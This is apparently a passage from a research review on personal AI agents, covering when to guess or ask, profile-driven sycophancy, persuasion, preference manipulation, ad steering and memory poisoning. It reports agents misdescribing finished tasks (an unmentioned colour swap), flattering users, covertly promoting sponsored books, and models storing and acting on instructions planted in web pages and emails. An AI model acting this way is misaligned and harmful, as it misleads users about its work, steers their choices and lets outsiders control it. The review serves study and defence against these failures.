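Some iPrefBench tasks are designed to break the pattern in the user's history. In 11 of them, the request contradicts a habit, such as when someone who always takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one. In 10, recent behavior shows that a preference has changed. In 13, the usual choice is unavailable.

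Agents made more mistakes with personal details in the first two groups than on the benchmark as a whole, but completed actions about as well as usual. When the usual choice was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent did better on details it could learn only by asking. Each group had few tasks, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that agents ask when something on the screen blocks them and often don't when they are making a doubtful assumption.

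Even then, some agents handled the obstacle badly. Jordan asked to reorder an insulated tumbler that was no longer available in cream, and would have accepted black. The agent ordered one in rose quartz and reported that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the colour. Another agent searched for an unavailable steak until it reached the 50-step limit.

### More history and more questions

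A richer user model can make an assistant better at guessing but less likely to ask for what only the user knows. Adding the 50 most relevant events from the user's history raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full log raised it no further. Its score on details it could learn only by asking hardly changed. With the full log, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also asked fewer necessary ones, and recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2%.

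Another experiment added a clarification phase, in which the agent had to go through the request and the history, list the details it couldn't settle, and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's task success rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, higher than Claude Opus 5's without the phase. Recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, while precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Qwen3.8-27B's task success rose from 26.2% to 35.4%.

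Whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a request. Working back from the percentages, Claude Sonnet 5 made about 48 requests for information without the phase and 226 with it. It got about 46 more ask-only details right, so avoiding each mistake took nearly four extra requests. By the rule, the phase is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about four times as bad as a request. It would be only just worth using for the dinner booking, where a mistake is five times as bad, but the case is much stronger for an irreversible purchase.

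iPrefBench leaves out the hardest decisions, because where the history gave weak or mixed evidence, the reviewers changed the data until it supported a clear preference. Real histories contain many details that an assistant can guess correctly with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, and whether it should ask about them depends on the stakes. The benchmark also counts every error equally and treats any question about an inferable detail as unnecessary, even one that would be sensible before paying a deposit. All its tasks concern a single invented person.

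### Questions that miss the gap

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had no history to draw on. Simulated users with 44 personas rewrote 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Across nine models, agents met an average of 69% of the original requirements when given the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten requests.

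The table shows how often each model asked the simulated users anything, how many questions it asked in total, and what share of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Information tasks involve finding and comparing things online, while action tasks involve steps such as booking or sending.

| Model | Asked in information tasks | Asked in action tasks | Questions | About an omitted requirement |
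|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

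GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but few of them were about anything the user had left out. Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about things the user had already stated were probably useful, since when users asked to review an action before it went ahead, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm.

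Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the rewritten requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clarification phase in iPrefBench may have worked better because it made agents look for every open detail, while any question satisfied this rule. There was also less that questions could fix in PersonaCUABench. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had tried to meet a requirement the user had stated and failed. Only 17% lost points solely on things the user never mentioned.

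### Acting with no request at all

Personal agents increasingly act before anyone asks, which makes Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, relevant again. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes 64 tasks without an instruction. In one, the user has just arrived at the office in the morning, and the agent can order the usual coffee, offer to order it, or stay silent. The right choice depends on the user's routine. The agent also has to refrain from acting if the user declines an offer.

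Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the strongest models tested, but it succeeded less than half the time on tasks that depended on the user's preferences or on judging when to step in. In 80% of its failures on tasks without an instruction, it either acted when it shouldn't have or did nothing when it should have. Mistakenly ordering a coffee costs the user little, but mistakenly booking a flight could cost a great deal.

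Agents can also be inconsistent. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of tasks for 56 simulated users whose preferences changed over time. Some tasks required the agent to get missing information from the user or its surroundings. With the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at least once in four attempts on 65% of tasks, but in all four on only 27%. One success is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle the next task correctly.

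### What simulated users leave out

All of these benchmarks use language models to play the user, and the simulated users' answers vary in quality. In iPrefBench, reviewers found that 86 of 89 answers were supported by the user's details and limited to what the agent had asked. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Several agents asked which year a trip was for, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the booking site had data only for 2024. Such answers make asking look less useful than it would be with someone who knew their own plans.

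Other differences make asking look harder than it is. A real person who is asked how many people are coming might reply, "Four, and can we make it 7:30?" iPrefBench instructs its simulated user never to volunteer information like this, so agents have to ask for the time separately.

Simulated users also don't get tired of questions, so these tests don't directly measure c. In PersonaCUABench, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and two people who rated some of the same results gave exactly the same score only about 37% of the time. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated users of another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real requests may therefore leave out more than those in the tests.

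### Between guessing and asking

An assistant can also act on its guess, tell the user what it assumed, and make the choice easy to reverse. This reduces the cost of a mistake, provided the user notices it in time. Let d be the probability that the user notices, r the cost of putting the mistake right, and n the cost of reading the message. The expected cost is then:

n + (1 − p)(d × r + (1 − d) × L)

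Suppose that reading the message costs 0.2, users notice 80% of mistakes, and changing a booking costs 1. With a non-refundable deposit, noticing the mistake doesn't recover the money, so r is the full 20. The lowest cost in each row is in bold:

| Detail | Guess silently | Guess and say so | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, free cancellation | 0.8 | **0.5** | 1.0 |
| Party size, free cancellation | 3.1 | 1.3 | **1.0** |
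| Restaurant, with deposit | 3.2 | 3.4 | **1.0** |

When cancellation is free, the best way to choose the restaurant is to guess and state the assumption. Stating the assumption also greatly reduces the expected loss from guessing the party size, though asking is still slightly better. If the user can't undo the booking, stating the assumption only adds to the expected loss.

Horvitz recommended similar compromises. He advised that systems limit the harm from wrong guesses, let users refine the results, and, when uncertain, do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of choosing a day. An assistant unsure where to book dinner could similarly find three restaurants with free tables and let the user choose.

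Benchmarks can penalise this kind of restraint. In 11% of the cases that lost points in PersonaCUABench, the agent had stopped before the final step because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review it, yet the scoring counted the task as unfinished.

Stating an assumption helps only if the message is accurate and specific. "Your table is booked" would not tell the user that the agent had assumed two guests. When simulated users in PersonaCUABench saw the agent's final message, they believed that 56% of failed action tasks were done. The figure was 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. In some of the tasks behind the 56% figure, the user had asked only for a draft, but in others the agent's report was misleading. The final message misdescribed the outcome in 26% of action tasks that lost points, ranging from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the less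 accurate models, users would have to check the booking, which takes more effort than answering a question beforehand.

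## How a profile affects agreement, persuasion and the user's own preferences

A profile can change what an assistant tells the user. It might make the assistant agree too readily or argue more persuasively. Over many conversations, the assistant might even change the preferences it is meant to serve. Deciding whether to guess or ask assumes that those preferences stay the same while the assistant learns them. The evidence that profiles have these effects varies a good deal in strength.

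### Agreement

An assistant can agree with a user without being sycophantic. Suppose a user's profile says they are an experienced home cook, and they write that chicken left out overnight is safe if reheated thoroughly. This is false, because some bacterial toxins survive cooking. An assistant that defers to the cook's experience here is sycophantic, but it may be correct to agree with the same cook about how long to rest a steak.

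*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement. The researchers, who work at Meta, built a test set called SycoDrift from 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented people. Every message contains a claim that is false, disputed or impossible to verify, and applies some pressure to agree, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. A language model graded the answers and, on a sample of 299, matched the majority view of three human annotators 92% of the time.

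The researchers gave the messages to 14 models, with different text placed before them. The table shows how each kind of text changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone:

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Own profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
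| Own profile, then a long series of science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation involving personal details, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The science, maths and coding questions alone | −1.45 |

The profiles were only a paragraph long. A likely explanation for the rise in agreement is that a matching profile makes the claim more believable, or makes contradicting the user seem ruder. The rise does not come simply from having a profile in the context, since another person's profile made little difference. Length doesn't explain it either, because the unrelated technical questions slightly reduced agreement.

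The long texts ran to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Putting the technical questions between the profile and the message cut the profile's own effect from 6.97 points to 3.87. Many assistants load memories at the start of a conversation, so if the same pattern holds in real products, the profile would most affect the answers to the first few questions.

Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, 16.6% from those in the middle, and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. A rise of 7 points is nearly a third of the average of these figures, which is about 22%. All 14 models became more sycophantic with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The size of the problem evidently depends on how developers train the model as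 well as on what is stored in its memory.

SycoDrift does not show how often this happens in everyday use, because its messages are designed to provoke sycophancy and its profiles are tidier than a real assistant's memories. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

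The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a profile distilled from it:

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation history | Change with profile |
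|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student. That would also explain why the profiles mattered so much even though the conflicts came from Reddit and had nothing to do with the students. In SycoDrift, by contrast, a profile that didn't match the message made little difference.

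Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Scout's profiles had no clear effect because the model may be poor at building them. Its results are also less reliable than the other models' because it produced nonsense for 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

The reason for GPT 5.1's result is less clear. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had good reason to train later models against sycophancy, but the experiment cannot show whether such training explains the result. With only 38 students, the study could also have missed a small increase. SycoDrift, which is much larger, found some increase for the later GPT-5.2.

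Models can also reflect a user's opinions without openly agreeing with them. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on ten political topics, with and without students' conversation histories. On average, the histories did not bring the explanations closer to the students' views. But the better a model could infer a student's politics from the history, the closer its explanations were to that student's views. On a four-point scale, explanations were a quarter to half a point closer when the model's understanding was very accurate than when it had none.

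GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. A student who asks for a neutral account of tax policy could therefore get one that favors their political views, even if they never told the assistant how they vote.

### Persuasion

A profile might also help a model change someone's mind by showing which arguments would appeal to them. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

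When GPT-4 had personal facts about participants, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such information. This result still stands, but it compares a personalised model with a human, so it doesn't separate the effect of the personal facts from that of GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

The fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant advantage for the personalised version (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this p-value was a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the experiment is compatible with anything from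 no benefit to a very large one.

A much larger study narrows this range. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation:

- They gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations accompanied by such information, along with demographic and political facts.
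- They trained a separate model to pick, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

These methods increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point in any experiment. Changing the models' instructions, without using any personal information, helped much more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

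The two studies differ in size and in how much the model could learn during the conversation. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each of three stages, so the six facts were a good part of what it knew about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed up to ten exchanges. In a longer conversation, even a model with no profile can find out what someone thinks and respond to it, so a profile has less to add. This may explain part of the difference in results, although neither study tested it directly.

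Earlier research on single messages also found more benefit from tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a significant effect in 20 of 33 tests of ChatGPT-written messages tailored to the recipient. Knowing the reader in advance matters more when the reader can't reply, as is usually the case in advertising.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals based on wrong information about the recipient did worse than generic ones in both studies. An assistant with an inaccurate profile could therefore be less persuasive than one with no profile.

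In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 participants about a decision on which they had no prior opinion: whether an imaginary city should follow expert advice and set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. A GPT-5.4 assistant then argued against the experts. In some conversations it tailored its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and in some it was warm, with praise and emojis.

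The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each made it less persuasive, and combining them brought persuasion back up, but not above the neutral version. The tailoring was rather clumsy, since the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, and a subtler version might do better. In every condition, even when the assistant knew nothing about them, most people who had first accepted the experts' recommendation rejected it after the conversation.

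Yazan and colleagues also describe a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows why a control group matters. In the first three, chatbots tailored their political arguments to each person, and a later analysis suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. In the fourth, Lin and colleagues added a group that received unpersonalised answers and found no significant difference.

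Models can be very persuasive without much help from a profile. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models instructed to supply information moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The advantage seems to come mostly from producing a lot of relevant information quickly.

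These experiments gave models a few facts collected for the study, whereas a personal agent may have months of conversations. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system designed for persuasion over several years. It stores how much a person currently trusts the agent, which strategies have worked on them, and how they make concessions. Such a record could be more useful for persuasion than a list of demographic facts, but the design alone is not evidence that it would sway real users more.

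### Five days of advice

Most persuasion studies involve a single conversation, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed people for five days. The Google DeepMind study analysed results from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Each person used one of three versions, assigned at random. The control version kept nothing between sessions, the memory version received summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

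People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and also found it more competent and useful. But closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Average closeness ratings over the five days were 4.16 for the control version, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and these differences were well within chance. Participants in the personalised groups did notice that the chatbot knew more about them, so a failure to notice the personalisation doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

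Memory may have affected what people told the chatbot. All three groups reported equally deep and intimate conversations, but when the researchers counted pieces of personal information in the messages, the number grew faster in the memory group. People in the memory group shared an estimated 3.34 pieces per session on average, compared with 3.04 in the control group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for this difference was 0.052, just above the usual cutoff. If the effect is real, memory encourages people to share more personal information that the chatbot can remember, perhaps without noticing.

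To measure reliance, the researchers had participants decide which of the AI's suggestions for using a household object to accept. The planned measure of over-reliance was how many impossible suggestions people accepted, and personalisation did not increase it. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group did, but this comparison was exploratory and the result could be due to chance.

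After the first session, both personalised groups reported lower uptake of the chatbot's advice than the control group. The memory version had no memories yet, only instructions to personalise, so the instructions themselves may have put people off. Uptake then rose in all groups, fastest in the survey group.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they felt seeking advice from other people. Comfort fell over the five days in the control and memory groups, but the survey group did not show the same fall for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Memory can't be the main cause of the fall, because the control group, which had no personalisation, also became less comfortable.

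Participants talked with the models for only five days and on assigned topics, so the relationships were short and somewhat artificial. The researchers also told the models not to speculate beyond what people had disclosed, so the study left out the inferred traits that make up much of a commercial profile. The results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect of memory on closeness, but they cannot rule out a gradual one over months or years.

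### When changing preferences pays

Over time, an assistant could satisfy its user more easily by influencing what they want. Designers usually treat preferences as fixed, so they equate better service with matching those preferences more closely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead allows for preferences that change and that an AI can influence.

The paper starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of how a system makes decisions over time. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The paper replaces the single reward function with a family of them, written Rθ, where each θ stands for a different set of preferences:

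M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

Θ is the set of preferences the person might come to have, and the system's actions can influence which θ in Θ that person ends up with. The same dinner can score well under one θ and badly under another, so an instruction to maximise reward is ambiguous until someone specifies which preferences to measure reward by.

Suppose an assistant books two dinners for a user who is curious about new restaurants. The user rates a new restaurant 7 out of 10 on average and the familiar trattoria 5. If they became settled in their habits, they would rate the trattoria 10 and a new restaurant only 3. Suppose also that one dinner at the trattoria, with some encouragement from the assistant, is enough to make them settled. The table compares two plans:

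| Plan | Ratings the user gives at the time | Judged by curious preferences | Judged by settled preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New restaurant twice | 7 + 7 = **14** | 14 | 6 |
| Trattoria twice | 5 + 10 = **15** | 10 | 20 |

An assistant rewarded for the ratings the user gives at the time would choose the trattoria twice. It would accept a worse first evening because the user would then be easier to please on the second. This plan is clearly worse by the user's original preferences, but the user would end up content and give the highest possible rating.

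A real attempt to influence someone might fail. Let q be the probability that the first dinner changes the user's preferences, and n the number of dinners that follow. The first dinner costs 2 rating points, and each later one gains 3 if the change has happened, so the attempt pays when:

3qn > 2

q has to exceed 67% if there is one later dinner, but only about 7% if there are ten. The longer the relationship, the smaller the influence needed to make an attempt worthwhile, and companies design personal agents for long relationships.

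An assistant rewarded only for tonight's rating would book the new restaurant, because it would get a 7 rather than a 5. Leaving later ratings out of the reward removes the incentive to change the user's preferences, but also the reason to plan ahead, for instance by booking early for an anniversary. Judging everything by the user's original preferences instead would protect the curious diner, but it would also penalize the assistant if the user later came to value a regular table for their own reasons.

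Training that rewards whatever raises ratings over time can strengthen behaviour that changes users' preferences, even if the system has no intention to manipulate anyone and no one designed it to do so. The paper argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

Separate studies have demonstrated parts of this process. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the opinion change produced by conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. Rewards can make models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using automatic judges that favoured values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than versions trained to favour the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to have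 this effect, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is.

They found less support for the common idea that people's ratings train models to flatter. In three datasets of human judgments, people preferred the more validating answer only slightly more often than the less validating one, and often when agreement was appropriate. None of these experiments involved a system that learned to change people's tastes to satisfy them more easily, but it remains possible that assistants in ordinary use have this effect.

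In a weaker version of the loop, the assistant becomes more confident because of its own choices, even if the user's preferences don't change. In the log of 20 dinners, 18 were at the trattoria, which gave a probability of 0.84 that the next one would be there. If the assistant books the trattoria ten more times and the user goes along with it, the same formula gives 28.5/32, or 0.89. To avoid this, the system would have to record which bookings the user asked for and give less weight to those it chose itself.

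### Advertising

Advertising gives a company another reason to influence what users want, because it can then earn money from particular choices as well as from satisfied users. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now shows ads on its free and Go plans, and that these depend on the topic of the current conversation, not on past chats or memories.

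Reports differ on whether ChatGPT also uses past conversations to choose advertisements. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper report published a few weeks earlier, states that ChatGPT uses history to personalise advertising. It also reports OpenAI's statement that it does not share personal data with advertisers. The two reports may describe different countries or settings. The current conversation therefore helps determine which advertisements people see, but it is unclear whether stored memories do too.

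Even a single conversation can reveal a lot about a user. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular groups of ChatGPT users, according to tests by the news site 404 Media summarised in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI told 404 Media that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it to select who sees an ad.

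In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* also announced better tools for measuring whether advertisements work. Such measurements could in principle become part of the reward that shapes an assistant's behaviour. Suppose the trattoria in the restaurant example pays the equivalent of one rating point for each booking, and the system counts the payment as part of its reward. The first dinner there now loses only 1 point, and a successful change of preference gains 4 on the second evening. Trying to change the user's preference then raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of working, compared with 67% without the payment.

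This calculation applies only if advertising revenue affects how the assistant chooses its answers. If advertisements only appear beside answers that the model produces independently, the incentive to use those answers to change the user's preferences is much weaker. The company would still gain from longer conversations, which give it more chances to show advertisements.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen without that separation. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which they had secretly marked one book in five as sponsored. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Detection accuracy is the share of the books people identified as promoted that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias:

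| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

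Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to promote them nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them, compared with the search engine. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce that rate. People who had been steered were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so most had no obvious reason to feel cheated. After learning about the experiment, about 5% of those who had been steered changed their minds and took the money.

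No account of ChatGPT's advertising mentions instructions like these, and the experiment did not test whether a profile would strengthen the effect. But a profile could let a personal agent make this kind of promotion harder to notice. If a user would be happy with any of three restaurants, the agent could always book the one that pays for promotion, and the user would have a good dinner without learning why the agent chose that restaurant.

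## How outsiders can write preferences into memory

A restaurant could win an agent's bookings without paying for promotion by getting the agent to remember that the user prefers that restaurant. This is a form of memory poisoning, in which someone causes an assistant to store a false or unauthorised memory that influences later sessions. They might do this through a web page or email that the assistant reads for the user.

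In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If the assistant has no memory, the effect usually ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates how the user wants invoices handled. An agent without memory might send one invoice to the wrong address, while an agent that saves the false preference could misdirect every later invoice too.

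Storing the text also makes it look like the user's own wish. Suppose an assistant checks the opening hours of a restaurant called the Harbour Grill, and text on the restaurant's website leads it to save "User prefers the Harbour Grill." A month later the user types, "Book dinner for tomorrow night." Nothing in the note shows that it came from the restaurant. An assistant that asks only when it is less than 80% sure could treat the note as strong evidence and book a table there without asking the user, who might have noticed the false preference if asked.

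### Attempts by real companies

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found 50 different promotional attempts to influence assistants' memories over 60 days. They came from 31 legitimate companies in fields including health, finance and food. The companies hid instructions in links with labels such as "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked got a summary, but the link also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

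The researchers found the links in email traffic, so they counted attempts rather than cases where an assistant stored a preference. Success varied by assistant and over time, and some behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies want to plant preferences, but it doesn't show how many users' assistants have stored one.

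### From a document to an action

For an attack to work, the system has to write the memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. These are the jobs of W, R and G in the notation introduced earlier, and the chance of success is:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

A low probability at any stage protects the user on a single request, but a stored memory can affect many requests. If it has an independent 10% chance of affecting each later request, it has a 65% chance of affecting at least one of the next ten.

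In *Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage. They put malicious text into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then asked assistants ordinary questions about them. Some of the planted memories concerned preferences, beliefs or personal facts, and others concerned actions an agent should take. The table shows how often each model stored a planted memory when it controlled its own memory tool, and how often it used one that had been retrieved for a related request:

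| Model | Stored: preferences and beliefs | Stored: actions | Used: preferences and beliefs | Used: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to plant a memory in, and it often told the user that it had found a suspicious instruction in the document. But once planted memories were in its context, it acted on them in 60% of the related agentic tests.

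The researchers measured the stages separately to see where attacks failed and to get enough cases to compare the models fairly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only about 15 of the 200 memories about actions, too few to reliably estimate what it does with such memories later. So for the later stages, they tested every model on a sample of 400 planted memories.

The 60–89% in the last column is therefore not the success rate of a complete attack. For actions, multiplying Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, including a retrieval rate of 94%, gives a complete-attack rate of about 4%. Across the six models, when the later request was on a related subject, complete attacks succeeded in 41–74% of tests for preferences and beliefs and 3–66% for actions. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, they succeeded in at most 1% of tests for preferences and beliefs and 5% for actions.

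Those low rates for unrelated requests depend on good retrieval. In the main tests, a separate language model chose the relevant memories and returned planted ones for fewer than 20% of unrelated requests. When similarity search chose the top five memories instead, it returned planted memories about actions for at least 98% of unrelated requests. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that this kind of retrieval never checks whether memories can be trusted. Assistants that load every memory into the context have no filter at this stage.

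The success rates for writing to memory also reflect strong attacks, since the researchers had refined the malicious text automatically. A cruder attack that tried to plant preferences and beliefs succeeded less than 5% of the time with the two GPT models and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 62–79% of the time with the other three models. On the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 attempts succeeded on each site, but the researchers chose these attempts from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. Newer models may resist the same text better.

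Planted product preferences and invented personal facts influenced later conversations most often. Models tended to treat a false health condition or religious practice as a firm requirement. An assistant booking dinner could rule out most restaurants in town because of a false note that the user keeps kosher, and it might never say why.

### How long a single exposure lasts

MemoryDojo follows what happens after the first session. Yang and colleagues gave agents sequences of tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and added malicious text to one result in the first task. The agents then carried on with ordinary work. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and a basic version of the attack:

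| Memory system | Stored the text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Acted on it in later tasks | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored the text nearly every time, but they differed greatly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti, for instance, returns short facts about how things are related, and these can omit the malicious instruction even when the full record contains it. Yang and colleagues tailored versions of the attack to each memory system, and these affected 30–71% of the sequences.

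An established user's memory gives some protection against planted text. When agents started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the planted text competed with more material at retrieval, and its effect fell with every system and disappeared with Letta. With Memora, agents acted on the planted text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences still had at least one such task.

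Planted memories can also multiply. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, which then looks like a precedent. In the basic tests, when later tasks retrieved malicious text, that text included a copy or rewritten version created after the first session in 18% to 40% of cases. Deleting the original note would therefore not always remove the malicious text from memory.

### A true preference with the wrong owner

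A planted memory can start from a true statement. In *Is it my preference?* (October 2026), Bu, Shen and colleagues tested agents that read posts by other agents on a simulated social network. Some posts truthfully reported that the posting agent's user preferred a certain tool, and each post was labeled with the agent that published it.

The memory systems often stored the preference as their own user's. In the three systems examined in detail, between 76% and 99% of the entries about the tool made this mistake and omitted the preference's source. Agents that retrieved such an entry chose the tool more than 90% of the time. When the entry named the right person, agents usually disregarded the preference and chose the tool only about 9% of the time.

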